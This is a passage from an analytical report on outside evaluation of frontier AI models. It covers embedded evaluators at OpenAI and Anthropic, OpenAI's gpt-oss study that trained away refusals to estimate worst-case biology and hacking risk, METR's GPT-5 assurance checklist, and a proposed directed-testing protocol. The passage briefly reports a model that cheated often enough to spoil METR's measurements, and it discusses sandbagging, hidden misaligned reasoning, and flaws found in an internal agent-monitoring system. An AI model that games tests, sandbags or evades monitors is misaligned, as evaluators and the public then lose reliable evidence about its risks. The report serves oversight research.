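2. Strong tests do not cause them to do so.
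3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, someone would be able to detect that reasoning.

The first three are claims that something is absent, so they need testers who can search thoroughly. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get code and data relevant to the claims, as well as results from reinforcement learning runs with the rewards and any available reasoning traces, and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints. An outsider with only the finished model could make some progress on the second claim but hardly any on the first or third.

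METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR will look for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed, and can choose what to investigate within the agreed limits. A second assessment will examine whether OpenAI's monitoring can detect such behaviour, but METR and OpenAI were still discussing its scope when Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) appeared.

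Transluce will examine whether the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training are good enough. It also plans to study, in 2027, how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That study could show whether an alarming result ever changes a launch, which can't be learned by testing a model.

Goodfire specialises in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. It will monitor training runs, help fix unwanted behaviour and report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement could also create a conflict of interest, because Goodfire may end up assessing a model it helped to improve. Financial auditors have rules against auditing their own work for the same reason.

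Companies' terms differ most on whom evaluators can talk to and what they can publish. The table compares the two embedded arrangements above with an earlier pilot at OpenAI, described in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Two people over three weeks |
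| Access | Similar to a risk assessment team's | Agreed models, periods and questions | Internal code and documentation |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information | People OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Some technical staff |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including supporting evidence | Sensitive information |
| Can evaluators disclose redactions? | Yes, and dispute them | Yes, and explain their effect | No |

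### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

Critics argue that OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Her comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

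METR had proposed in October that outside evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than that proposal.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can use a set procedure to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving them deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are assessing.

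The critics are right that the arrangement falls short of the promise. An evaluator with an employee's access wouldn't be limited to a fixed list of questions and colleagues, and four months isn't permanent, although Altman never used that word. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may be meeting its separate commitment under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. He is also glad that the company agreed to credible assessors and useful investigations without being forced to.

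Whether the limits make the evidence worse depends on the claim. Apollo mainly needs the records of a training run to find out whether that run rewarded deception. But assessors who want to know whether OpenAI has overlooked or hidden something can't rely on a list of questions that OpenAI approved in advance.

What an assessor learns from interviews also depends on who chooses the interviewees. Suppose 40 people worked on a training run and two of them know about a worrying result that nobody wrote up. An assessor who interviews ten people at random has about a 44% chance of meeting at least one of them. If the company picks the ten, it can ensure that the assessor meets both or neither. Letting assessors suggest names helps only if they already have some idea whom to ask.

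Employees could also approach Apollo themselves, but if they aren't on the approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An unlisted employee who wanted to report a problem would therefore have to let OpenAI know that they were talking to an assessor. Few people are likely to do that so soon after OpenAI's dismissals.

### What Apollo can tell the public

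Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. The confidential information can include the evidence for a conclusion, so readers may be unable to check why Apollo reached it.

The rules for what employees tell Apollo are stricter. If an engineer mentions, for example, that the team stopped a test early, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

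Such a refusal, like a client's refusal to give its auditor a requested statement, is a reason to rely less on the company's assurances in that area, though it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Testers' right to disclose limits on their access therefore has some value even when the underlying evidence stays secret.

Readers need this kind of disclosure most when testers report finding nothing. If Apollo reports that a model attempted subversion, readers can take the finding seriously without seeing the transcript, especially if OpenAI doesn't dispute it. But if Apollo finds no attempt, readers need to know how many records it searched and what OpenAI withheld.

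### Early results

At the end of November 2026, Apollo's two reports were not yet out, but an earlier pilot gives some evidence that deeper access helps outside testers find problems. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. CNA reports that the two researchers found several new vulnerabilities. They could hardly have examined this internal system through a public chatbot.

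The pilot also shows how restrictive terms can reduce what the public learns. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. They couldn't disclose the redactions independently, although they expect more transparency in future. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards it was using, but they hadn't verified this. Readers therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word that the problems outsiders had found were gone, as they did with GPT-5.5's safeguards.

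In both this pilot and the Hugging Face investigation, outsiders learned things from internal records that they couldn't have learned from the finished model. But neither compared the same evaluators with and without deep access, so we can't tell from them how much better that access would make outsiders at drawing out a model's capabilities.

### What access cannot supply

Outside testers sometimes can't get a reliable result even with good access. METR had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol but couldn't reliably estimate its time horizon because the model cheated so often. A developer with the same tasks would have had the same problem.

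Some of the developer's advantages also come from having more money and staff. A fine-tuning interface is of little use to a non-profit that can't pay for a long training run. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that developers have given METR free use of their models. This reduces the problem but makes METR dependent on developers in another way.

Staff are harder to provide. If all six members of Apollo's team work full time, they will put in roughly 500 days of work over four months, whereas the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had at most 18 days on site between them. But Apollo's team is still tiny compared with the company it is assessing.

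Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks. But in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs notes that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. When a company shares more material, its evaluators have to be more selective about what they review.

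Hiring more evaluators would help, but it requires funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model. Formosa Deportiva carried the article as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If developers pay, evaluators could gain staff but lose some independence.

A team that stays at Anthropic for years could learn how each new model responds to prompts and notice when the company changes its methods. A four-month visit gives evaluators less opportunity to do that, which is a good argument for the permanent access Amodei promised.

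### The cost to developers

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues warn that a grey-box tester could work out a model's size and parts of its design from the probabilities the model returns. Someone with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack. A tester who learns how to get past a company's filters has information criminals would want, even if the tester never intends to share it.

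Evaluators who work for several companies could also accidentally carry knowledge between them. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and CNA reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. But experience with many companies' models is also one of the main things METR has to offer.

Technical measures can reduce the risk. A company can log the files outsiders open, give them accounts that expire, and let them run white-box tests through an interface without giving them the weights. In the METR and Redwood pilot, OpenAI gave the researchers devices that stayed in the building and had staff accompany them. More advanced methods could let outsiders verify facts about a model without seeing confidential data, but these are not yet efficient enough for routine use on large models.

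All of this takes up the developer's staff time, and a long evaluation could interfere with a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to manage the evaluators' requests and using standard terms to avoid long negotiations. They think the benefits of wider access might outweigh these drawbacks, partly because companies already agree to many outside assessments that the law doesn't require.

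A secret is harder to protect when it is also evidence about risk. Suppose a company changed a model's design so that it did more of its reasoning without writing it down. Competitors would want to know how, but the change would also make the reasoning traces less useful for catching misbehaviour. An evaluator who couldn't see or discuss the design might reassure the public on the basis of traces that no longer showed much of the model's reasoning. According to Reuters' reporting, carried by NDTV, this overlap between trade secrets and risk is a key sticking point in the negotiations.

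### Does working inside weaken independence?

An evaluator can work on a company's premises and still be independent. Financial auditors often work in their clients' offices, and they would learn much less if they stayed away. Evaluators' independence depends more on who controls their questions, contact with staff, reports and future access than on where they work.

A bank can't send its inspectors away because it dislikes their findings, but no law obliges Anthropic and OpenAI to keep inviting evaluators such as METR. The wish to be invited back affected some of the drafting of the Hugging Face report, and evaluators who work in a developer's offices and hope to stay for years could feel that pressure more strongly.

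Even so, better access can be worth some loss of candour. The developer's break-even figures in the worked example of reassuring reports also apply to an embedded outsider. If embedding raised the outsider's chance of detecting a dangerous capability from 50% to 90%, its reassurance would be worth more than before as long as it reported more than about 56% of the dangers it detected. Only very restrictive contract terms or very timid evaluators would cancel out a gain that large. If embedding raised the chance only to 60%, the outsider would have to report more than about 83% of them.

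Readers can't see how candid an evaluator has been, but evaluators can at least disclose what a company made them leave out. METR stated at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report* that none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions from the summary of their pilot, so the summary's readers have less basis for judging whether anything important is missing.

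## Developer tests run under an outside tester's direction

A developer that won't lend its tools to outsiders could instead let them decide how its staff use those tools. In *directed developer testing*, the developer runs a test to an outside tester's specification while that tester watches. The company's weights and training software stay in-house, and the outsider doesn't need the money or staff for a large training run. The examples published so far give outsiders only part of this control.

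### Who decides what

Five decisions shape the result of any test:

- the question, including which attacker the tester has in mind and what score would count as dangerous
- the elicitation method
- how to run the test, including which checkpoint to use and when to stop
- who sees the raw output
- what to write in the conclusion

A developer that tests its own model makes all five decisions. The table shows who made them in three recent arrangements and who would make them in directed developer testing.

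| | gpt-oss review | GPT-5 checklist | Review of Anthropic's argument about automated research | Directed developer testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | OpenAI | METR | Anthropic | Outsider |
| Elicitation method | OpenAI, after outside advice | METR, with information from OpenAI | Anthropic, mainly a staff survey | Outsider, with the developer's advice |
| Running the test | OpenAI | METR | Anthropic | Developer, while the outsider watches |
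| Raw output | Reviewers saw transcripts from an earlier model | METR saw its own results but not the records behind OpenAI's answers | METR saw some unpublished material | Outsider sees everything |
| Conclusion | OpenAI on the model, METR on the method | METR | METR | Outsider |

It is useful for an outsider to control the conclusion even when the company has made most of the other decisions, because the outsider can at least report that the test was weak. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did this with Anthropic's staff survey. METR (2026) also committed to publishing another review if Anthropic changed its report in ways that affected METR's opinion. However, an outsider who reports that a test was weak still doesn't know what results a better test would have produced.

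### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers therefore tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

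The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained separate versions for biology and hacking.

The researchers taught the biology version to use a web browser and trained it on public and internal question sets. In early experiments, it had fallen furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the written instructions for an experiment. So the researchers had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. They trained the hacking version on 264 security puzzles. It could search the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions.

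Training made a large difference on some of the biology tests. The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the trained version outscored the experts. The trained version still did worse than the experts at correcting protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower than o3 on the others. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold for biological risk.

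The hacking version improved very little. OpenAI reports in the gpt-oss model card that this version scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and that no model completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach High in either field.

The study's claim that a capability is absent rests on much more effort than most such claims, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and their harnesses were simple. An attacker might also get more out of the model by training it on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

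### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has studied hacking by AI agents. They received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and a one-hour question session with the researchers. METR (2025) also lists transcripts from o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained the same way. The reviewers therefore commented on a trial run, while OpenAI could still change the method before its final experiments on gpt-oss.

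Reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. It added training data on correcting protocols, wrote a new protocol test whose answers weren't online, and replaced an outdated virology test. It also tried a stronger harness for hacking, and reported separately how often the model had failed because it refused.

OpenAI explained why it had declined the other three urgent recommendations:

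- One would have had it apply a "best of N" method, which generates several attempts and picks the best, to every test. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little from the rest. In the hacking tests, Wallace and colleagues found that neither this nor the other extra methods they tried added more than four percentage points.
- Another was to stop using ProtocolQA, a test of correcting laboratory protocols, in deciding whether a model was High. OpenAI replied that the test was imperfect but that no other test gave the same warning.
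- The third was a comparison that would have shown how far open models could fill in for closed ones that refuse. OpenAI expected to learn little from it, because closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks that it mostly used.

These are reasonable explanations, though the first and third depend on OpenAI's own earlier results.

METR's own summary, published in October 2025, said it had made 17 recommendations, six of them highly urgent. It considered five of those six implemented and the other partly addressed. METR understood OpenAI to claim that it had incorporated nine of the 17, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The ninth may be the one METR counted as partly addressed.

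OpenAI's and METR's totals also don't quite match. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked six as urgent, the other six on OpenAI's list of 12 would have to come from the five recommendations METR didn't make. OpenAI may have merged recommendations that overlapped. A published list of every recommendation, with its author and OpenAI's response, would have prevented the confusion.

OpenAI only partly addressed what was probably the most important recommendation, METR's request for clear criteria for rating a model High. METR noted that o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so a model's rating seemed to depend heavily on that one test. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that also considers likely attackers and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in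 advance, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. The reviewers therefore couldn't check what score would have led OpenAI to stop the release, although they could help it measure the model better.

In its review, METR also asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI fixed problems that had caused an earlier version of the test to overestimate performance, then reran all the models. This improved the evidence and made the models look less dangerous, as did METR's later check of GPT-5.4's runs for exploits.

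SecureBio came closer to directed testing. Besides reviewing the method, it tested a version of gpt-oss after OpenAI had done the expensive fine-tuning, using its own benchmarks and manual attempts to get dangerous help. It found that this version generally did better than DeepSeek R1, a rival open model without such training, but was less reliable and thorough than o3. However, SecureBio had to accept the fine-tuned model as OpenAI delivered it, so good test questions could not have made up for poor training.

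### Could outsiders have repeated the work?

OpenAI argues that having outsiders review the study was more productive than having them repeat it, because few organisations outside the major laboratories could have run the training. It hopes to use the same approach wherever outsiders can't practically run a test themselves.

OpenAI has an interest in this argument, because if readers accept a review in place of a second test, the company doesn't have to open its training system to outsiders or risk a second result that contradicts its own. It could also have lent outsiders the infrastructure, as it lends them models and computing power for other tests. That might have been slow or risked exposing trade secrets, but those objections are separate from whether outsiders have the skill to run the test.

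The study's results weaken the argument somewhat. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. Researchers outside the big companies had already removed refusals from open models many times, often by cheaper methods, so an outside team with modest resources might have got much of the same gain. The expensive training barely improved hacking performance, so such a team might have come close to the same result there without it.

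But nobody could have known this before someone ran the expensive experiment. If a small team had found little danger, a larger training run might still have found more. OpenAI's argument is therefore strongest for the claim that danger is absent. It is weaker as a reason for having no outside attempt, because a cheap attempt that beat OpenAI's score would have shown that OpenAI's elicitation was inadequate.

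### The GPT-5 assurance checklist

Outside testers can also ask a developer whether it knows of anything that would undermine their results. METR, which evaluated GPT-4.5 in partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, tried checking the company's internal results for the model. Such checks can show whether a developer reported its scores correctly, but the scores may still understate the model's ability. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 completed 2% of professional-level hacking challenges with 12 attempts at each, and warned that its results were probably lower bounds.

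For GPT-5, METR spent three weeks on its own tests and also gave OpenAI what it called an assurance checklist. This set out what METR had to assume for its results to be meaningful and asked the company about each assumption. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI summarises some of the answers:

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or otherwise make METR's results misleading | OpenAI hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
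| The model wasn't much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or sabotaging research | Its abilities fitted the trend in computing power used for training, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the main results, and of no elicitation technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

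The last answer is directly relevant to the elicitation advantage. METR used its own methods to estimate GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes. That estimate alone couldn't show whether OpenAI had a private harness that would have doubled it. An engineer at OpenAI would know, and the company had to commit to an answer on the checklist.

The answers didn't change METR's estimate, but METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says they made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. OpenAI's system card says the information gave METR much higher confidence in its conclusions than in earlier pre-launch tests.

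A made-up example shows how much such answers could help. The fully candid outsider from the earlier worked example detects a dangerous capability half the time, and the outsider's reassurance lowers the chance of danger from 30% to 17.6%. Suppose the developer knows about half of the dangers this outsider misses, and admits to them 80% of the time when asked in a questionnaire. Together, the two would catch 70% of dangerous models, and their reassurance would lower the chance of danger to 11.4%.

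But the gain depends on the developer's candour, and METR could not independently verify the answers. A company could know of a technique that improved performance by 30% and decide that this wasn't "drastic". A company that had never looked for a better technique could truthfully report that it knew of none. Or a company could be honestly mistaken, as OpenAI might have been about its agents' message boards before its staff noticed them.

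Lucas Sato of METR explained in an online comment that METR had redacted the checklist's specific wording and some further details from its published report. He said that none of the redactions affected its conclusions. But unlike METR, readers see only a summary of OpenAI's answers, so they can't judge whether those answers were plain or carefully qualified.

The checklist also didn't address all of METR's concerns. METR had not taken rigorous precautions against sandbagging, so a capable enough model could have deliberately undermined its tests. It thought this was very unlikely for GPT-5, partly because of OpenAI's answers. METR expects to need stronger methods, perhaps including fine-tuning, as models get closer to dangerous levels. It also said it got access too late for OpenAI to prevent some of the harms it was testing for, such as internal misuse of the model or theft of its weights.

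METR has since made such questions a regular part of its work. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) says that the GPT-5 evaluation inspired a plan to assess risk across the industry, partly using information that METR requests from companies. OpenAI's answers for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 updated a questionnaire from METR's study of four developers that spring. METR has no formal powers in these arrangements, which it defends as a way to try out methods without the friction of an official oversight relationship. That is a fair defence of an experiment, but a reader who needs to rely on the answers would still want someone to check them.

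### A design for one absence claim

A directed test would replace some of these assurances with work that an outsider could watch. Consider a developer that makes the following claim about a new model:

*Even with $1 million of further training, this model cannot correct errors in laboratory protocols as well as an experienced biologist.*

A test of this claim could have seven steps. Developers and outsiders have tried parts of it, but the full sequence is a proposal.

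| Step | Who does it | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before training starts, write down the attacker, the budget, the methods and the score that would refute the claim | Outsider, with the developer's advice | In part: OpenAI says it set biology thresholds in advance, but it chose them itself and kept them private |
| 2. Write 200 new tasks, give the developer 100 for practice and keep 100 secret | Outsider | In part: outside testers write private questions, but this division is a proposal |
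| 3. Recover a capability that someone has planted in a test model | Developer | Researchers have done this in experiments; using it to check a developer's effort is a proposal |
| 4. Remove the real model's refusals and fine-tune it up to the budget | Developer | Yes, for gpt-oss |
| 5. Watch the training, including the settings, spending and scores | Outsider | Proposal; the gpt-oss reviewers commented on the method beforehand |
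| 6. Give the trained model the secret tasks and read all the output | Outsider | In part: SecureBio tested a fine-tuned gpt-oss |
| 7. Write and publish the conclusion | Outsider | Yes, for other kinds of review |

The first step stops either side from moving the threshold after seeing the score. METR prefers that developers publish thresholds and keep them the same across models. When new tests make that difficult, it suggests sharing updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation. In this example, the outside tester might ask experienced biologists to attempt the tasks and set the threshold at their median score, say 50%.

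The secret tasks protect against two opposite errors. A developer that knew every question could train the model to do badly on them while it stayed capable of similar work. A more conscientious team could mistakenly train the model on the answers, which would overstate its ability. If the model does much better or worse on the secret tasks than on the practice ones, the outside tester has a reason to investigate.

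Keeping the tasks secret takes care because the model runs on the developer's computers. OpenAI already offers not to retain some outside testers' data. The outside tester could also wait until training is over to send the tasks, so that nobody could change the training in response.

The outsider also needs a rule for deciding whether the developer has trained the model enough. Suppose the model scores 38% on the practice tasks after a quarter of the budget, 44% after half and 49% at the end. That is below the 50% threshold, but the last doubling of the budget added five points, and the model would probably cross the threshold with a little more money. The outsider could report that the claim held for $1 million, but not that the model was near its limit. Scores of 38%, 41% and 41% would be more reassuring, although they could also mean that the developer was using the wrong method.

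The transcripts can help distinguish these explanations. Many of the hacking failures that Wallace and colleagues describe had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misread the output of its tools or gave up on promising approaches. It didn't try to use its browser in 74% of cases. An outsider who saw such failures could ask for a better harness and another run. The protocol should therefore reserve some of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for requests the outsider makes after reading the first results.

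The outside tester should write the conclusion, even if the developer disagrees with it. The developer could remove narrowly defined secrets and publish a reply. If the developer stopped the test early or refused a request, the tester could report that.

### Recovering a planted capability

An outside tester can watch a developer spend $1 million on a test without knowing whether its staff are trying to do well. The planted-capability check would measure their effort by giving them a similar problem with a known answer.

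Someone other than the developer's testing team would take a model with a known ability and train it to hide that ability, as in the password-lock experiments. The testing team would have to recover the ability without the password, using the same methods and budget that it planned to use on the real model. The outsider would then calculate

share recovered = (score after elicitation − score while locked) / (score with the password − score while locked)

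Suppose the model scores 20% while locked and 70% with the password. A team that raises the locked model's score to 65% has recovered 45 of the 50 hidden points, or 90%. A team that raises it only to 40% has recovered 20 points, or 40%, and a low score from that team on the real model would be much weaker evidence that the real model lacks the ability being tested.

The hidden ability should resemble the one in the claim but not be dangerous. It could be the ability to correct protocols for harmless experiments, for example. Some of the test models should have no hidden ability, so that the team can't assume every low score is false. Others should have one that appears only when they use tools, because the researchers in the sandbagging experiments missed a model like this.

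One success wouldn't prove much, because a team whose methods recover hidden abilities only 60% of the time would still pass more often than not. It would pass five checks in a row about 8% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a team succeeds at least 90% of the time, the outsider would need to see about 29 successes without a failure. Running that many checks at full budget would be expensive, so in practice the check would be better for catching very poor elicitation than for certifying excellent elicitation.

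The larger weakness is that the team may try hard on the planted model and then relax on the real one. The outsider could make a sudden drop in effort easier to see by requiring the developer to use the same training code and settings for both models, and comparing the logs, although settings that suit one model may not suit the other. If a team failed the check, readers would have good reason to distrust its low scores. A pass would be weaker evidence in the team's favour, partly because artificial locks may be unusually easy to undo.

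### What a directed test could be worth

The formula from the worked example gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose that the developer's tools give the test a 90% chance of detecting the capability (*s* = 0.9), and that the outsider reports 95% of what the test detects (*h* = 0.95). The remaining 5% allows for redactions and for things the outsider never saw. If the reader starts with a 30% estimate that the model has the capability, a reassuring report lowers it to

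0.3 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) / [0.3 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) + 0.7] ≈ 5.9%

In the same example, a report from a candid but poorly equipped outsider left the estimate at 17.6%, and one from a skilled developer that was candid half the time left it at 19.1%. If that developer had been fully candid, its report would have lowered the estimate to 4.1%. Directed testing would therefore provide most of the benefit of the developer's skill without requiring the reader to trust the developer's account of the result.

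This arrangement still requires the developer to make an honest effort. The outsider's control over the conclusion raises *h* directly, but *s* depends on work by the developer's staff, and an observer may not be able to tell whether that work is good.

### How directed testing could fail

Half-hearted elicitation is the most obvious risk. The staff could follow every line of the protocol and still choose mediocre training examples or leave a fault in the harness. If this lowered *s* to 0.6, the chance of danger after a reassuring report would be 15.6%, but readers who trusted the protocol would think it was 5.9%. The planted-capability check and the practice scores might expose the problem. A small elicitation attempt by outsiders would also help, because the developer would have to explain why its own methods failed on any task that the outsiders' cheaper methods solved.

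The developer could also narrow the protocol while negotiating it. In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of its guidelines had also invited suggestions about safeguards, but the final version didn't. OpenAI didn't ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a start-up that trained the model heavily for legitimate biology and then released the result. Together, such limits can leave out the route that a real attacker would take, though OpenAI may have had good reasons for each one, especially with a launch approaching.

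If such limits excluded a quarter of the ways a model could be dangerous, *s* would fall from 0.9 to 0.675, and the chance of danger after a reassuring report would be 13.3%. If elicitation were also half-hearted, that chance would be 19.7%, higher than the 17.6% for the poorly equipped outsider.

Publishing the outside tester's first draft of the protocol beside the final version would let readers see what the developer had negotiated away. Current confidentiality terms could prevent this. In a passage about the missing criteria for a High rating, METR's summary of the gpt-oss review originally mentioned differences between the early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers the contents of such drafts confidential. METR did so and says the edit didn't change its conclusions. Before a directed test began, the developer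 and the tester would need to agree that both could publish the history of the protocol.

The outside reviewers might also be unable to judge the method. OpenAI argued for a review partly because few outsiders have the expertise to run such training, but people who have never run it may also struggle to recognise when others do it badly. Some faults are visible without that experience. METR could see that OpenAI needed training data closer to ProtocolQA and should report refusals separately. But reviewers with only a document and an hour of questions would find it much harder to judge whether a learning rate was too low or a different kind of reward would have worked better.

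Former employees of AI companies have some of the necessary experience, and so do the staff of rival developers, as the exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI showed. But rivals would have their own interests and would probably not be allowed to see the training code. An independent team could instead gain experience by fine-tuning open models, including gpt-oss. Since OpenAI published the weights, the team could also try to beat OpenAI's scores, which would test both the team's skill and OpenAI's original claim.
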